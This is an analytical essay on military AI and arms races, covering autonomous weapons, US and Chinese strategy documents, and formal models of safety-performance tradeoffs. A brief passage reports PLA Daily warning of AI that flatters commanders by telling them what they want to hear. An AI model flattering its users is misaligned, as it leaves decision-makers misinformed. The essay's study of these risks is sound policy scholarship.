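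They expect the results to depend on the opponent. A government would face less opposition at home to invading a much weaker country. It would also be more willing to risk small clashes with an equal, any of which could escalate. Weaker countries that could no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers might turn to terrorism or assassination. Wars with few people on the battlefield would also be harder for journalists and legislators to observe, making war crimes easier to hide.

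Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They call this assumption optimistic and expect many weapons to fall short of it, but they make it to show that their conclusion does not depend on weapons being inaccurate. If machines halved the deaths in each war but wars became more than twice as common, total deaths would still rise.

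The argument also implies that better engineering makes the problem worse, because an excellent robot can replace the soldiers that an unreliable one still needs nearby. More testing would not help, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a rule that an army may use autonomous weapons in combat only where it also has a meaningful number of people on the battlefield.

Altmann and Sauer give reasons to think that unmanned systems increase willingness to use force, but they do not measure the effect. They cite war games that, in their view, confirm the link, but players in a war game do not face voters or grieving families, which are the pressures the argument is about. They also say that the political risk of casualties matters especially in democracies. A dictator who already tolerates heavy losses has less to gain politically from sparing soldiers.

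Machines that spare soldiers could also prevent wars, because a promise to defend an ally is easier to believe if fewer people would die keeping it. Robert Work made a broader version of this argument at Brookings (2016), saying that keeping American conventional forces superior would strengthen deterrence and make a clash with a large power less likely.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 were autonomous and programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If the Soviets had known this, the decision to start a war would have been entirely theirs, and they might have been more likely to turn back. But autonomy is a poor way to make a threat because a rival cannot see it. The United States would have had to convince the Soviets that the ships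 really were autonomous, and Moscow might have thought it was bluffing.

Cheaper force therefore helps both a government that wants to invade and one that wants to deter an invasion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument is strongest for wars against weak countries, which have few autonomous weapons and little else to deter an attack.

### Talk of a race with China

Leaders can also weaken safety constraints by talking about a race, whether or not one exists. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organizations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative risks to human survival to discard established risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the level of danger above which someone must act to reduce it. For example, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at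 most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

Starr thought that engineers should estimate risks and that elected governments, drawing on public values, should decide which risks to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both. They say developers have also borrowed and loosened terms such as "safety case," which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The looser meanings let a company appear to meet a standard its product has not met. They call this safety co-option and warn that it could leave the US military with unreliable systems that adversaries can exploit.

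The rhetoric is well documented. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." The Kroc Institute notes that Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the US military an "AI-first" force. In a speech at SpaceX days after the strategy's release, he praised Elon Musk's method: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell."

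It is harder to show that this talk has made weapons less safe. Cruz was speaking about rules for AI developers in general, not about weapons tests, and a requirement that Hegseth considers dumb may have nothing to do with safety. Officials can also warn about a rival while asking for more testing. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, urged the United States to compete harder with China but also recommended better testing, partly because it expected Russia and China to field less tested systems.

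Starr's career suggests that safety standards can survive an arms race. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, supported the decision to use atomic weapons against Japan, and developed his methods during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West use his example to argue that competition with China does not force anyone to abandon risk thresholds. If they are right, U.S. officials who lower those thresholds do so by choice.

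## The view that there is no AI arms race

Some scholars deny that the AI arms race that officials cite exists. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, as writing that countries are competing over technology in every part of their economies as well as in war, and that this "is not really an arms race." Scharre made a fuller case in 2021. The view still has prominent supporters. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by the war scholar Lawrence Freedman, the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono and others that question the idea of an AI arms race.

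### AI is not a weapon

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in most industries, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Countries can compete to adopt such a technology without being in an arms race. He thinks AI's civilian uses may matter more than its military ones in the long run, even for military power. Industrial wealth, for example, paid for armies and empires. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia.

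James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that most of the competition is between companies seeking profit. He notes that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) similarly argues that people mistake competition for market share among a few American and Chinese companies for a contest between nations.

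Britain and Germany had an arms race in ships that depended on electricity, even though electricity was not a weapon and its main uses were civilian. Britain launched the first dreadnought in 1906. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains that electrical communications and range finders let a dreadnought aim its heavy guns together at long range, which was its crucial advance over earlier battleships. Similarly, Roff and Scharre are right that the competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, but there could still be one in AI-enabled weapons. To find out, one has to look at what militaries are buying.

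### What militaries spend on AI

Scharre relies on Wallace's definition of an arms race, which sets a threshold of 10 percent annual growth in military budgets. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions but thinks they don't meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons.

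Scharre still held this view when Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He put AI at about 1 percent of the US defense budget. "That's not even a priority," he said, naming the F-35 fighter as the Pentagon's real priority. His figure came from a Bloomberg count made a couple of years earlier, so it can't be used to judge the 2026 and 2027 budgets. He also said the Pentagon has no good figure of its own.

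A small share of the budget is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wallace's test measures how fast the whole budget grows. Suppose AI spending had doubled every year from $5 billion while the rest of a $700 billion budget stayed flat. AI spending would have reached $80 billion after four years, but the whole budget would never have grown by much more than 5 percent in a year. The United States would have passed Wallace's threshold only in the fifth year.

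A small share of military spending can also buy a very powerful weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 percent of US economic output in 1944. The military used more than a third of that year's output, so the bomb took about 1 percent of military spending, roughly the share that Scharre gives for AI.

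### Can a spending test detect a race in quality?

The main objection to Scharre's argument comes from Huntington's view that a qualitative race need not raise budgets. If Huntington was right, a test based on spending will miss the kind of race that AI seems most likely to cause.

The best reply is that without such a test, any modernization counts as an arms race. Armies are always replacing old equipment, usually with a rival in mind. Scharre points out that under Wallace's definition, a state that modernizes is not automatically in an arms race, even if it is trying to compete with another country. If it were, rivals would be in arms races over radios and trucks, and the term would not help anyone decide when to worry.

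This reply shows that the definition needs a threshold, but it does not have to be based on spending. Jennings's standard for the Cold War, for instance, was how often new weapons made old ones obsolete. The United States and China probably don't meet that standard either, because AI has not made their ships and aircraft obsolete even once. But they could meet it later without spending more.

Other writers put the contest somewhere between ordinary modernization and an arms race. Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence ‘Arms Dynamics’*, calls it an "arms competition," partly because neither country wants to start a war with the other soon. This is a poor reason, because a definition that requires war to be likely can't be used to test whether arms races make war more likely. She also finds that technological progress itself is the main force behind the contest. That is a better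 reason to doubt that it is an arms race, since Wallace required that the rivalry drive up spending. Stefka Schmid and three colleagues also reached a middle position in 2025. According to PEASEC, their research group, they concluded that countries have opportunities to cooperate on AI but rarely use them.

### Why armies might test their weapons anyway

Scharre also argues that armies have their own reasons to want safe, reliable weapons, whatever their rivals do. A weapon that breaks down or attacks the wrong target endangers the soldiers who use it. Military equipment often has to withstand harsher conditions than commercial equipment, and armies accept extra weight or less convenience in exchange for durability. Bureaucracy also slows them down. In the 2025 interview, Scharre estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the leading edge of AI, which does not suggest a reckless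 rush.

He also doubts a claim he often hears in Washington, that China will automate more readily because its government does not trust its own people. The current and former Chinese officers he has talked to are skeptical of AI and want humans to supervise it.

But armies that want safe, reliable AI may not know how to get it, or be able to tell whether they have it. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, were immature in reliability and might not suit the usual methods of checking software. In a 2019 assessment that Congress had ordered, RAND found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications."

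A military with a slow bureaucracy can still rush parts of a program. The F-35, for example, took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre concludes that bureaucratic slowness is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding."

The strongest evidence that armed forces can stay careful during a rivalry comes from submarines. Scharre notes that the US Navy's submarine force has an extremely low accident rate, thanks to strict procedures, while the Soviet and later Russian force has had a much higher one. Both forces belonged to the same rivalry, so the rivalry alone did not determine how safe they were.

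Although Scharre believes there is no AI arms race, he thinks militaries could enter a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each accepts more risk to field AI before the others. He thinks the danger is greatest in wartime. He also worries that China's military may take more risks because it feels behind. If Xi Jinping ordered the military to deploy a drone, Scharre suggests, it might do so despite a high failure rate.

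### How the word "race" can do harm

In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is that everyone will believe there is a race and hurry to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that it will fall behind. Roff also worried that describing the competition in military terms could lead to policies that make conflict more likely. Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race and to show rivals that they take testing seriously, for instance by visibly investing in it.

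The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes two cases in which the United States raced against an opponent that was not really racing. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a lead in long-range missiles, so they pushed for a crash program. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty. The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one. The Bulletin accepts that the American scientists were right to go ahead, given how little they knew.

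Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI. Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. Its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

These examples show that a false belief in a race can make a country build weapons sooner. They also complicate the claim that there is no race, because a country that arms against an imaginary lead gives its rival a real lead to worry about. But they don't show that talk of a race weakens testing, which is the part of Scharre's warning that matters most for safety, and the evidence for that is thin. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common ways of describing AI and found that competition was the most frequent. This shows that such talk is common, but not that it has led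 anyone to skip a test.

### A contest of adoption

Scharre thinks the real military competition is over adoption. In his view, the United States and China have access to roughly the same AI. Even if American companies are six to twelve months ahead, their lead doesn't help a military that takes five years or more to use their technology. The winner will be the military that works out how to organize itself around AI, as armies once had to do with tanks and aircraft. Scharre said it was unclear which of the two countries had the advantage.

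Ding and Dafoe make a more definite prediction, based on the history of electricity. They expect general-purpose technologies to change armed forces slowly and in many small ways, and to favor countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Britain's navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire all its guns from one central point. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread much faster. The first modern one appeared in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913.

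Russia's experience is their main evidence that industry matters. Its forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for the country to take full advantage of electricity in war. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

Other scholars expect AI to narrow the gaps between militaries. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it could spread quickly and make early leads hard to keep. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) observes that freely available models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months. Ding and Dafoe would answer that a military can have the technology without using it well, just as a navy that bought one electric generator had not electrified its fleet.

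The war in Iran suggests that adoption can be quicker than either Scharre or the history of electricity implies. Späth writes that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system used Anthropic's Claude to help planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The Pentagon had started Maven almost a decade earlier, in 2017, but Anthropic first released Claude only in 2023. Building the system and training people to use it may take years, but adding a newer model takes much less time.

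A lead in adoption should last longer than a lead in software, because a rival cannot copy trained units and years of experience as easily as it can copy a program. The leader would therefore have less reason to hurry. But testing is one of the steps between having a model and fielding it, so a rival that wanted to adopt AI faster would be tempted to shorten the testing.

An adoption contest could also become an arms race by any definition. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that cheaper and more capable drones may favor "affordable mass," and therefore the industrial powers that can mass-produce them. If leaders came to believe that the number of drones would decide a war, they would try to outproduce their rivals, and their military budgets could grow at the rates Wallace had in mind.

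## The view that moving fast is the safer course

If military strength depends on adopting AI quickly, waiting is also dangerous. Many American officials think that rivals are less likely to attack a country that fields AI early, and that if war does come, fewer of its soldiers and fewer civilians will die. On this view, delaying a useful system by a year for testing leads to deaths that accident reports don't record.

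President Donald Trump gave the official version of this view in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House directive on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. He wrote that AI can protect American troops, "minimize harm to civilians" and keep the United States technically superior to its rivals. He added that competitors were already using AI and autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." If he is right about them, American restraint would leave the best weapons with states that are less careful about using them.

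### Deterrence, soldiers and civilians

A lead is supposed to prevent war by convincing a rival that it would lose. Robert Work made this argument about American conventional forces in 2016, and Trump promised in his memorandum to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage." But a lead can deter only a rival that knows about it. AI is hard to observe from outside, so a government that wants its AI to deter a rival has to reveal some of it, which also helps the rival copy or counter it.

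The benefit to soldiers is easier to see. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, described a drill in which a team had to enter a building to kill a terrorist leader. A small AI-piloted drone flew through first and sent video to the commander's tablet. Within minutes the team knew which rooms were empty, where the target was and where family members were sleeping. Flournoy, who disclosed that she had advised the drone's maker, Shield AI, wrote that this reduced the risk to each member of the team. But the drone only sent video, and people still decided whom to shoot, so the case for fielding it quickly doesn't apply to a weapon that chooses its own targets.

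Some scholars go further and argue that refusing to use AI is wrong. In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) begin with the weaknesses of human planners. Staff officers work by hand, under time pressure, with more data than they can absorb. They fall into groupthink or stick too closely to the first option they are given, as when helicopter crews choose battle positions from an initial list. Software could compare competing explanations systematically, find enemy troops in satellite images and help estimate the harm a strike would do to civilians. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that ignoring this help, and so potentially exposing soldiers and civilians to more risk, "would be irresponsible and unethical."

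Meerveld and colleagues want AI to support decisions that people still control, although their paper's title sounds like an endorsement of autonomous weapons. They note that such weapons are generally considered illegal and immoral. They also want commanders to know how a system works and what it bases its decisions on, which takes time to establish. Their argument is a good reason to use AI eventually, but it doesn't show how soon an army should field a particular system. They give examples of possible benefits without measuring how many lives AI would save.

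More accurate targeting may not spare civilians if an army also attacks more targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the AI-assisted air campaign against Iran began at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. An army that attacks twice as many targets must halve its error rate to avoid making more mistakes. But a faster campaign may also end the war sooner, so the daily rate of strikes alone doesn't determine how many civilians are harmed.

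Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the argument from precision. In the institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she says that the models are so inaccurate that speed is "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting." Settling the dispute would require error rates for AI-assisted and ordinary strikes under similar conditions, which neither Khlaaf's remark nor Trump's memorandum provides.

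### "Speed wins"

Hegseth had ordered the military to move fast on AI five months before Trump's memorandum. On January 9, 2026, he signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins," and he used the phrase "AI arms race" without qualifying it. He also told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

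AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth therefore seems to be saying that it is better to field systems that sometimes misbehave than to wait for better ones. But he doesn't define the word, and because the memo is about bureaucracy, he could have meant agreement among offices. He doesn't estimate either risk.

An invented example shows why the estimates matter. Suppose a new system would save ten soldiers a month in a war, and testing it takes six months. Waiting for the tests would mean 60 more deaths. If skipping them adds a 20 percent chance of a failure that kills 200 people, the expected toll is 40 deaths, so the army should go ahead. If it adds a 40 percent chance, the expected toll is 80, and the army should wait. In peacetime, waiting would lead to hardly any deaths, yet Hegseth told officials to approach such tradeoffs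 "as if we were at war."

He could answer that nobody knows when peace will end. The United States was fighting Iran within two months. But its forces chose targets there using Maven, which the Pentagon had been developing for years. The war shows the value of having AI ready, but not that the military can safely skip the work of getting it ready.

The strategy requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that in a speech that month he called such barriers "operational risks, not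 simply bureaucratic inconveniences." On its face, the board's waiver power could extend to directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons.

Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show the rest of the military how to move faster. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project must report monthly, and Hegseth ordered measures of how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but no measure of errors or accidents. An official who must report speed but not accidents has a clear reason to see a long test as a failure.

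Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they criticize the Pentagon for not building up its ability to evaluate what it buys. In May 2026 it increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects, and by mid-August it had said nothing about their status.

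They think the 30-day rule may defeat its own purpose. In one 2025 test, leading models made things up in answer to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and task. Newer models may do better, but people still need to learn where each one fails. An operator who sees a confidently worded list of targets with exact coordinates may trust the model too much, then stop using it after a few bad mistakes. The military would then gain nothing from having adopted the model on schedule.

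### A memorandum that asks for speed and assurance

Trump's June memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first." Three of the new policy's four pillars are adoption, which means removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment"; adaptation, which means fitting commercial and open-source AI to government work; and accountability, which keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties.

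The remaining pillar, assurance, bears most directly on safety. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or substantially change a system without federal approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-mission, but it also removes one way for a supplier to stop a use it considers dangerous. A system can therefore become more dependable for the military without becoming safer for anyone else.

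Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to take charge of assurance and directs no money to it. They are right about the money, since the reliability research and AI test range that the memorandum calls for both depend on funds from Congress. Their point about the office needs qualifying, because Trump gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and he ordered standard testing methods by the same deadline. But these officials' assignments are to write documents, and Trump did not give any of them the specific job of checking each system before soldiers use it or of stopping one that fails.

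The one-month deadline for new models, which Kane and Chaudhry also attribute to the memorandum, comes from the January strategy. Trump asked for advanced models "without delay" and gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing. The faster purchasing and the testing methods were due on the same October day, so agencies could start buying faster before anyone had used the new methods on a real system. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI was also short-staffed, with only three of its ten positions filled by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

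### What Chinese military writers want

Trump did not name the competitors that he accused of disregarding human oversight, but China is the one American officials worry about most. Its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants to move fast. *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026), an October article in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels. Engels wrote that once armies put a technical advance to use, it forces changes in how they fight, often against their commanders' will.

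Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, mostly in journals with ties to the PLA. Many discuss using AI to speed up the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it. One general looks forward to "instant kills." But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of this use of AI and no sign of working systems. They also mention a January 2026 report on Chinese state television that one operator could control more than 200 drones.

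The same writers worry about reliability. They say that the PLA lacks real combat data, that models produce false information, and that an enemy could fool the models with fake signals or maps. Some fear that machines will make errors no human would make, and that people may overlook these errors because they are hard to imagine. An earlier review, CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, found that Chinese experts were also concerned about weak military standards and poor testing. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned commanders of the "severe threat" from AI that tells them what they want to hear (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

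Official writers also insist on human control. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 5 percent to 6 percent. Lim cautions that because nothing appears in PLA Daily without official approval, the figures show what the institution is willing to promise, but not what its officers believe or what it would do in a war.

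These sources are evidence that China's military has thought about control, but they don't prove that China will be careful. The military may have given less thought to escalation. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of it, while CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* describes a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles in which many experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation. The two reviews covered different publications, so scholars may be expressing a fear that people writing for the military rarely mention.

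Lim also thinks that China's leader, Xi Jinping, may be turning to AI because he doesn't trust his own officers. Five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the military have since lost their posts. Frightened officers may exaggerate how ready their units are, and AI tools that rely on their reports would repeat the exaggeration. Tools that rely mainly on sensor data would be less affected. If Lim is right, China may be weaker than its purchases of AI suggest but also more likely to overestimate its chances in a war, and a faster American program would not correct that mistake.

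### If the rival speeds up too

The case for speed also requires the lead to last. Hegseth named the effort to set up the new Autonomous Warfare Command "Project Agincourt," after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army. Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France eventually won the war, around 1453. If leads in AI are short, a state must keep fielding new systems to stay ahead, which puts constant pressure on testing.

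The comparison with Agincourt is also odd because a better weapon beat larger numbers there, while one of the new command's aims is "winning the cost exchange," which means using cheap drones to destroy or wear down more expensive weapons. That depends heavily on making many of them. Wang and colleagues note that China, as a leading producer of cheap drones, may already have an advantage here. The United States could move quickly and still end up in a competition that suits China better.

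China is also speeding up. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology, and a Chinese general then urged the PLA to automate decisions in real time, according to *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Sizov, 2026). By 2020 Xi had already made AI part of his plan for modernizing the military, so much of this would probably have happened without the American strategy and the war in Iran, though the timing might suggest a response to them. This supports the officials' claim that American restraint would not stop China.

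American speed may still affect China's. Chinese military researchers study how to fight an opponent that uses AI, and some have warned that AI weapons could start an arms race by making it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. American analysts react to China in much the same way. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* recommends that the United States respond to Chinese investments in AI-enabled surveillance by investing in deception and ways to counter sensors, while also talking to China about responsible use. Investing in deception need not speed up anyone's decisions. But if each side responds by shortening its kill chain, the result will be the arms race in speed that Scharre described, and neither will gain the lead that was supposed to deter the other.

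The case for fielding systems quickly is therefore stronger for some than for others. A drone that scouts a building makes soldiers safer even if the enemy has one too, so an army has good reason to field it as soon as it works. A system whose main benefit is deciding faster than the enemy loses most of that benefit when the enemy catches up, but it can still pick the wrong target.

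## Whether racing must mean cutting corners

Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" makes sense only if careful testing would set the United States back in its race with China. Scholars call this the safety-performance tradeoff, in which a state can field either a more capable version of a technology or a less capable one that is safer and that it understands better. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out when rivals facing this choice will take dangerous risks. These models show what follows if governments face certain choices and want certain things, not what governments will do. Some of the results are the opposite of what most people would guess.

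### Arms that feed on each other

The best-known early model is about how fast rivals arm, not how safely. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war, supposed that a state adds arms because its rival has them, holds back because its own arms are a burden, and has some standing grievance that would make it arm anyway. In the simplest version the two rivals are identical. If x is one side's arms and y is the other's, then

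yearly change in x = k × y − a × x + g

and the same equation holds for y with the letters swapped. Here k is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, a is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it, and g is the grievance. The buildup stops when both changes reach zero, which happens when each side has g/(a − k).

If a = 0.6 and g = 10 (illustrative values, not estimates for any real country), each side would settle at about 17 units of arms if neither reacted to the other. With k = 0.5 each settles at 100, and with k = 0.55 at 200. Once k reaches 0.6, arms grow without limit. Near that point, a slightly stronger reaction leads to a much higher level of arms.

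AI could push two rivals toward this point in at least two ways. States that can't measure each other's AI may react more strongly, which raises k. Cheap drones are less of a burden than ships or aircraft, which lowers a. In the example, cutting a from 0.6 to 0.55 while k stays at 0.5 also doubles both arsenals. But Richardson's equation treats all weapons alike and leaves out testing, so it can't show whether states take less care when they race faster.

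In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) added quality, budgets and human control to Richardson's equations. They ran 5,000 simulations, under different assumptions, in which a dominant country and a rising one both built autonomous weapons. They counted an arms race whenever a country's defense spending rose by more than half in five years. About 40 percent of the runs produced one, and the rising country won 74 percent of those races.

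They then capped autonomy, so that weapons could suggest actions but needed human approval to carry them out. Arms races fell to 29 percent of runs, but the dominant country won only 12 percent of them, because the contest had shifted to quantity. This fits Huntington's claim that limits on quality push states to compete on quantity, though the cap still made races rarer.

In Wilmes and van Waas's simulation, the country that required more human control tended to lose. This is weaker evidence that caution is a handicap than it seems, because the result follows largely from how they set up the simulation. They represented stricter ethics as more operators per weapon and longer training, so human control cost money and brought no benefit in combat.

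### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) make safety central to their model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They note that the model also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

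Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster, which matters only if the team was going to win anyway, and the chance of that is 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

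s = μ / (e × n)

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean fewer precautions, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Greater enmity has the same effect.

The table shows the risk of disaster that their formulas give when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
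| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' abilities generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are nearly level will each cut precautions to get ahead of the other. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. For example, when enmity is low and ability matters little, the race is safer if every team's ability is public than if each team knows only its own.

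Later models differ on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) found that two are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes the players less reckless. In his model, all players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines whether that level can last. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, and finds that splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Theory therefore suggests that two rivals are enough to create the danger, but it can't settle whether military AI would become more dangerous if more states joined the competition between the United States and China.

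### When safer technology raises the risk

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once, but states can also wait, learn more about a weapon and field it later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to field a weapon or wait.

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state can wait or field any version up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest. Below level 3, it is also more likely to cause a disaster, and the danger is greatest when a state fields the most capable version it can build. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. If nobody wins and no disaster happens, each state has some chance of moving up a level before the next round.

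The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e again stands for enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster, but they may still risk one.

In one example, e is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The leader's cautious version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time and a 45 percent chance of winning. Its most capable version is much more likely to win, with an 80 percent chance if its disaster risk is 15 percent, for instance. In each round, a state below level 3 has a one-in-four chance of learning enough to move up a level.

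Stafford and colleagues then varied the disaster risk of using the most capable version. When the risk is below about 17 percent per attempt, both states always field the most capable version they have. From about 17 percent, the laggard can hold back, and the leader uses only its cautious version unless the laggard catches up. Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold back too, and both use the cautious version if they draw level. These are the safest outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing its plan alone. Two states that expected the worst of each other might end up with a less safe outcome.

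The last column of the table follows from the same settings.

| Disaster risk per attempt with the most capable version | What the states do at the start | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses its cautious version and the laggard waits | about 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most capable versions | about 17% |

Cutting the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent therefore more than quadruples the total risk. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people use a safer technology more boldly, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Once both states are using their most capable versions, further improvements reduce the total risk, but slowly. At 10 percent per attempt, the total is still about 11 percent.

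In this model, greater enmity never lowers the total risk, but it makes safety research more likely to do so, because bitter rivals already field dangerous versions of the technology and can't become much less careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

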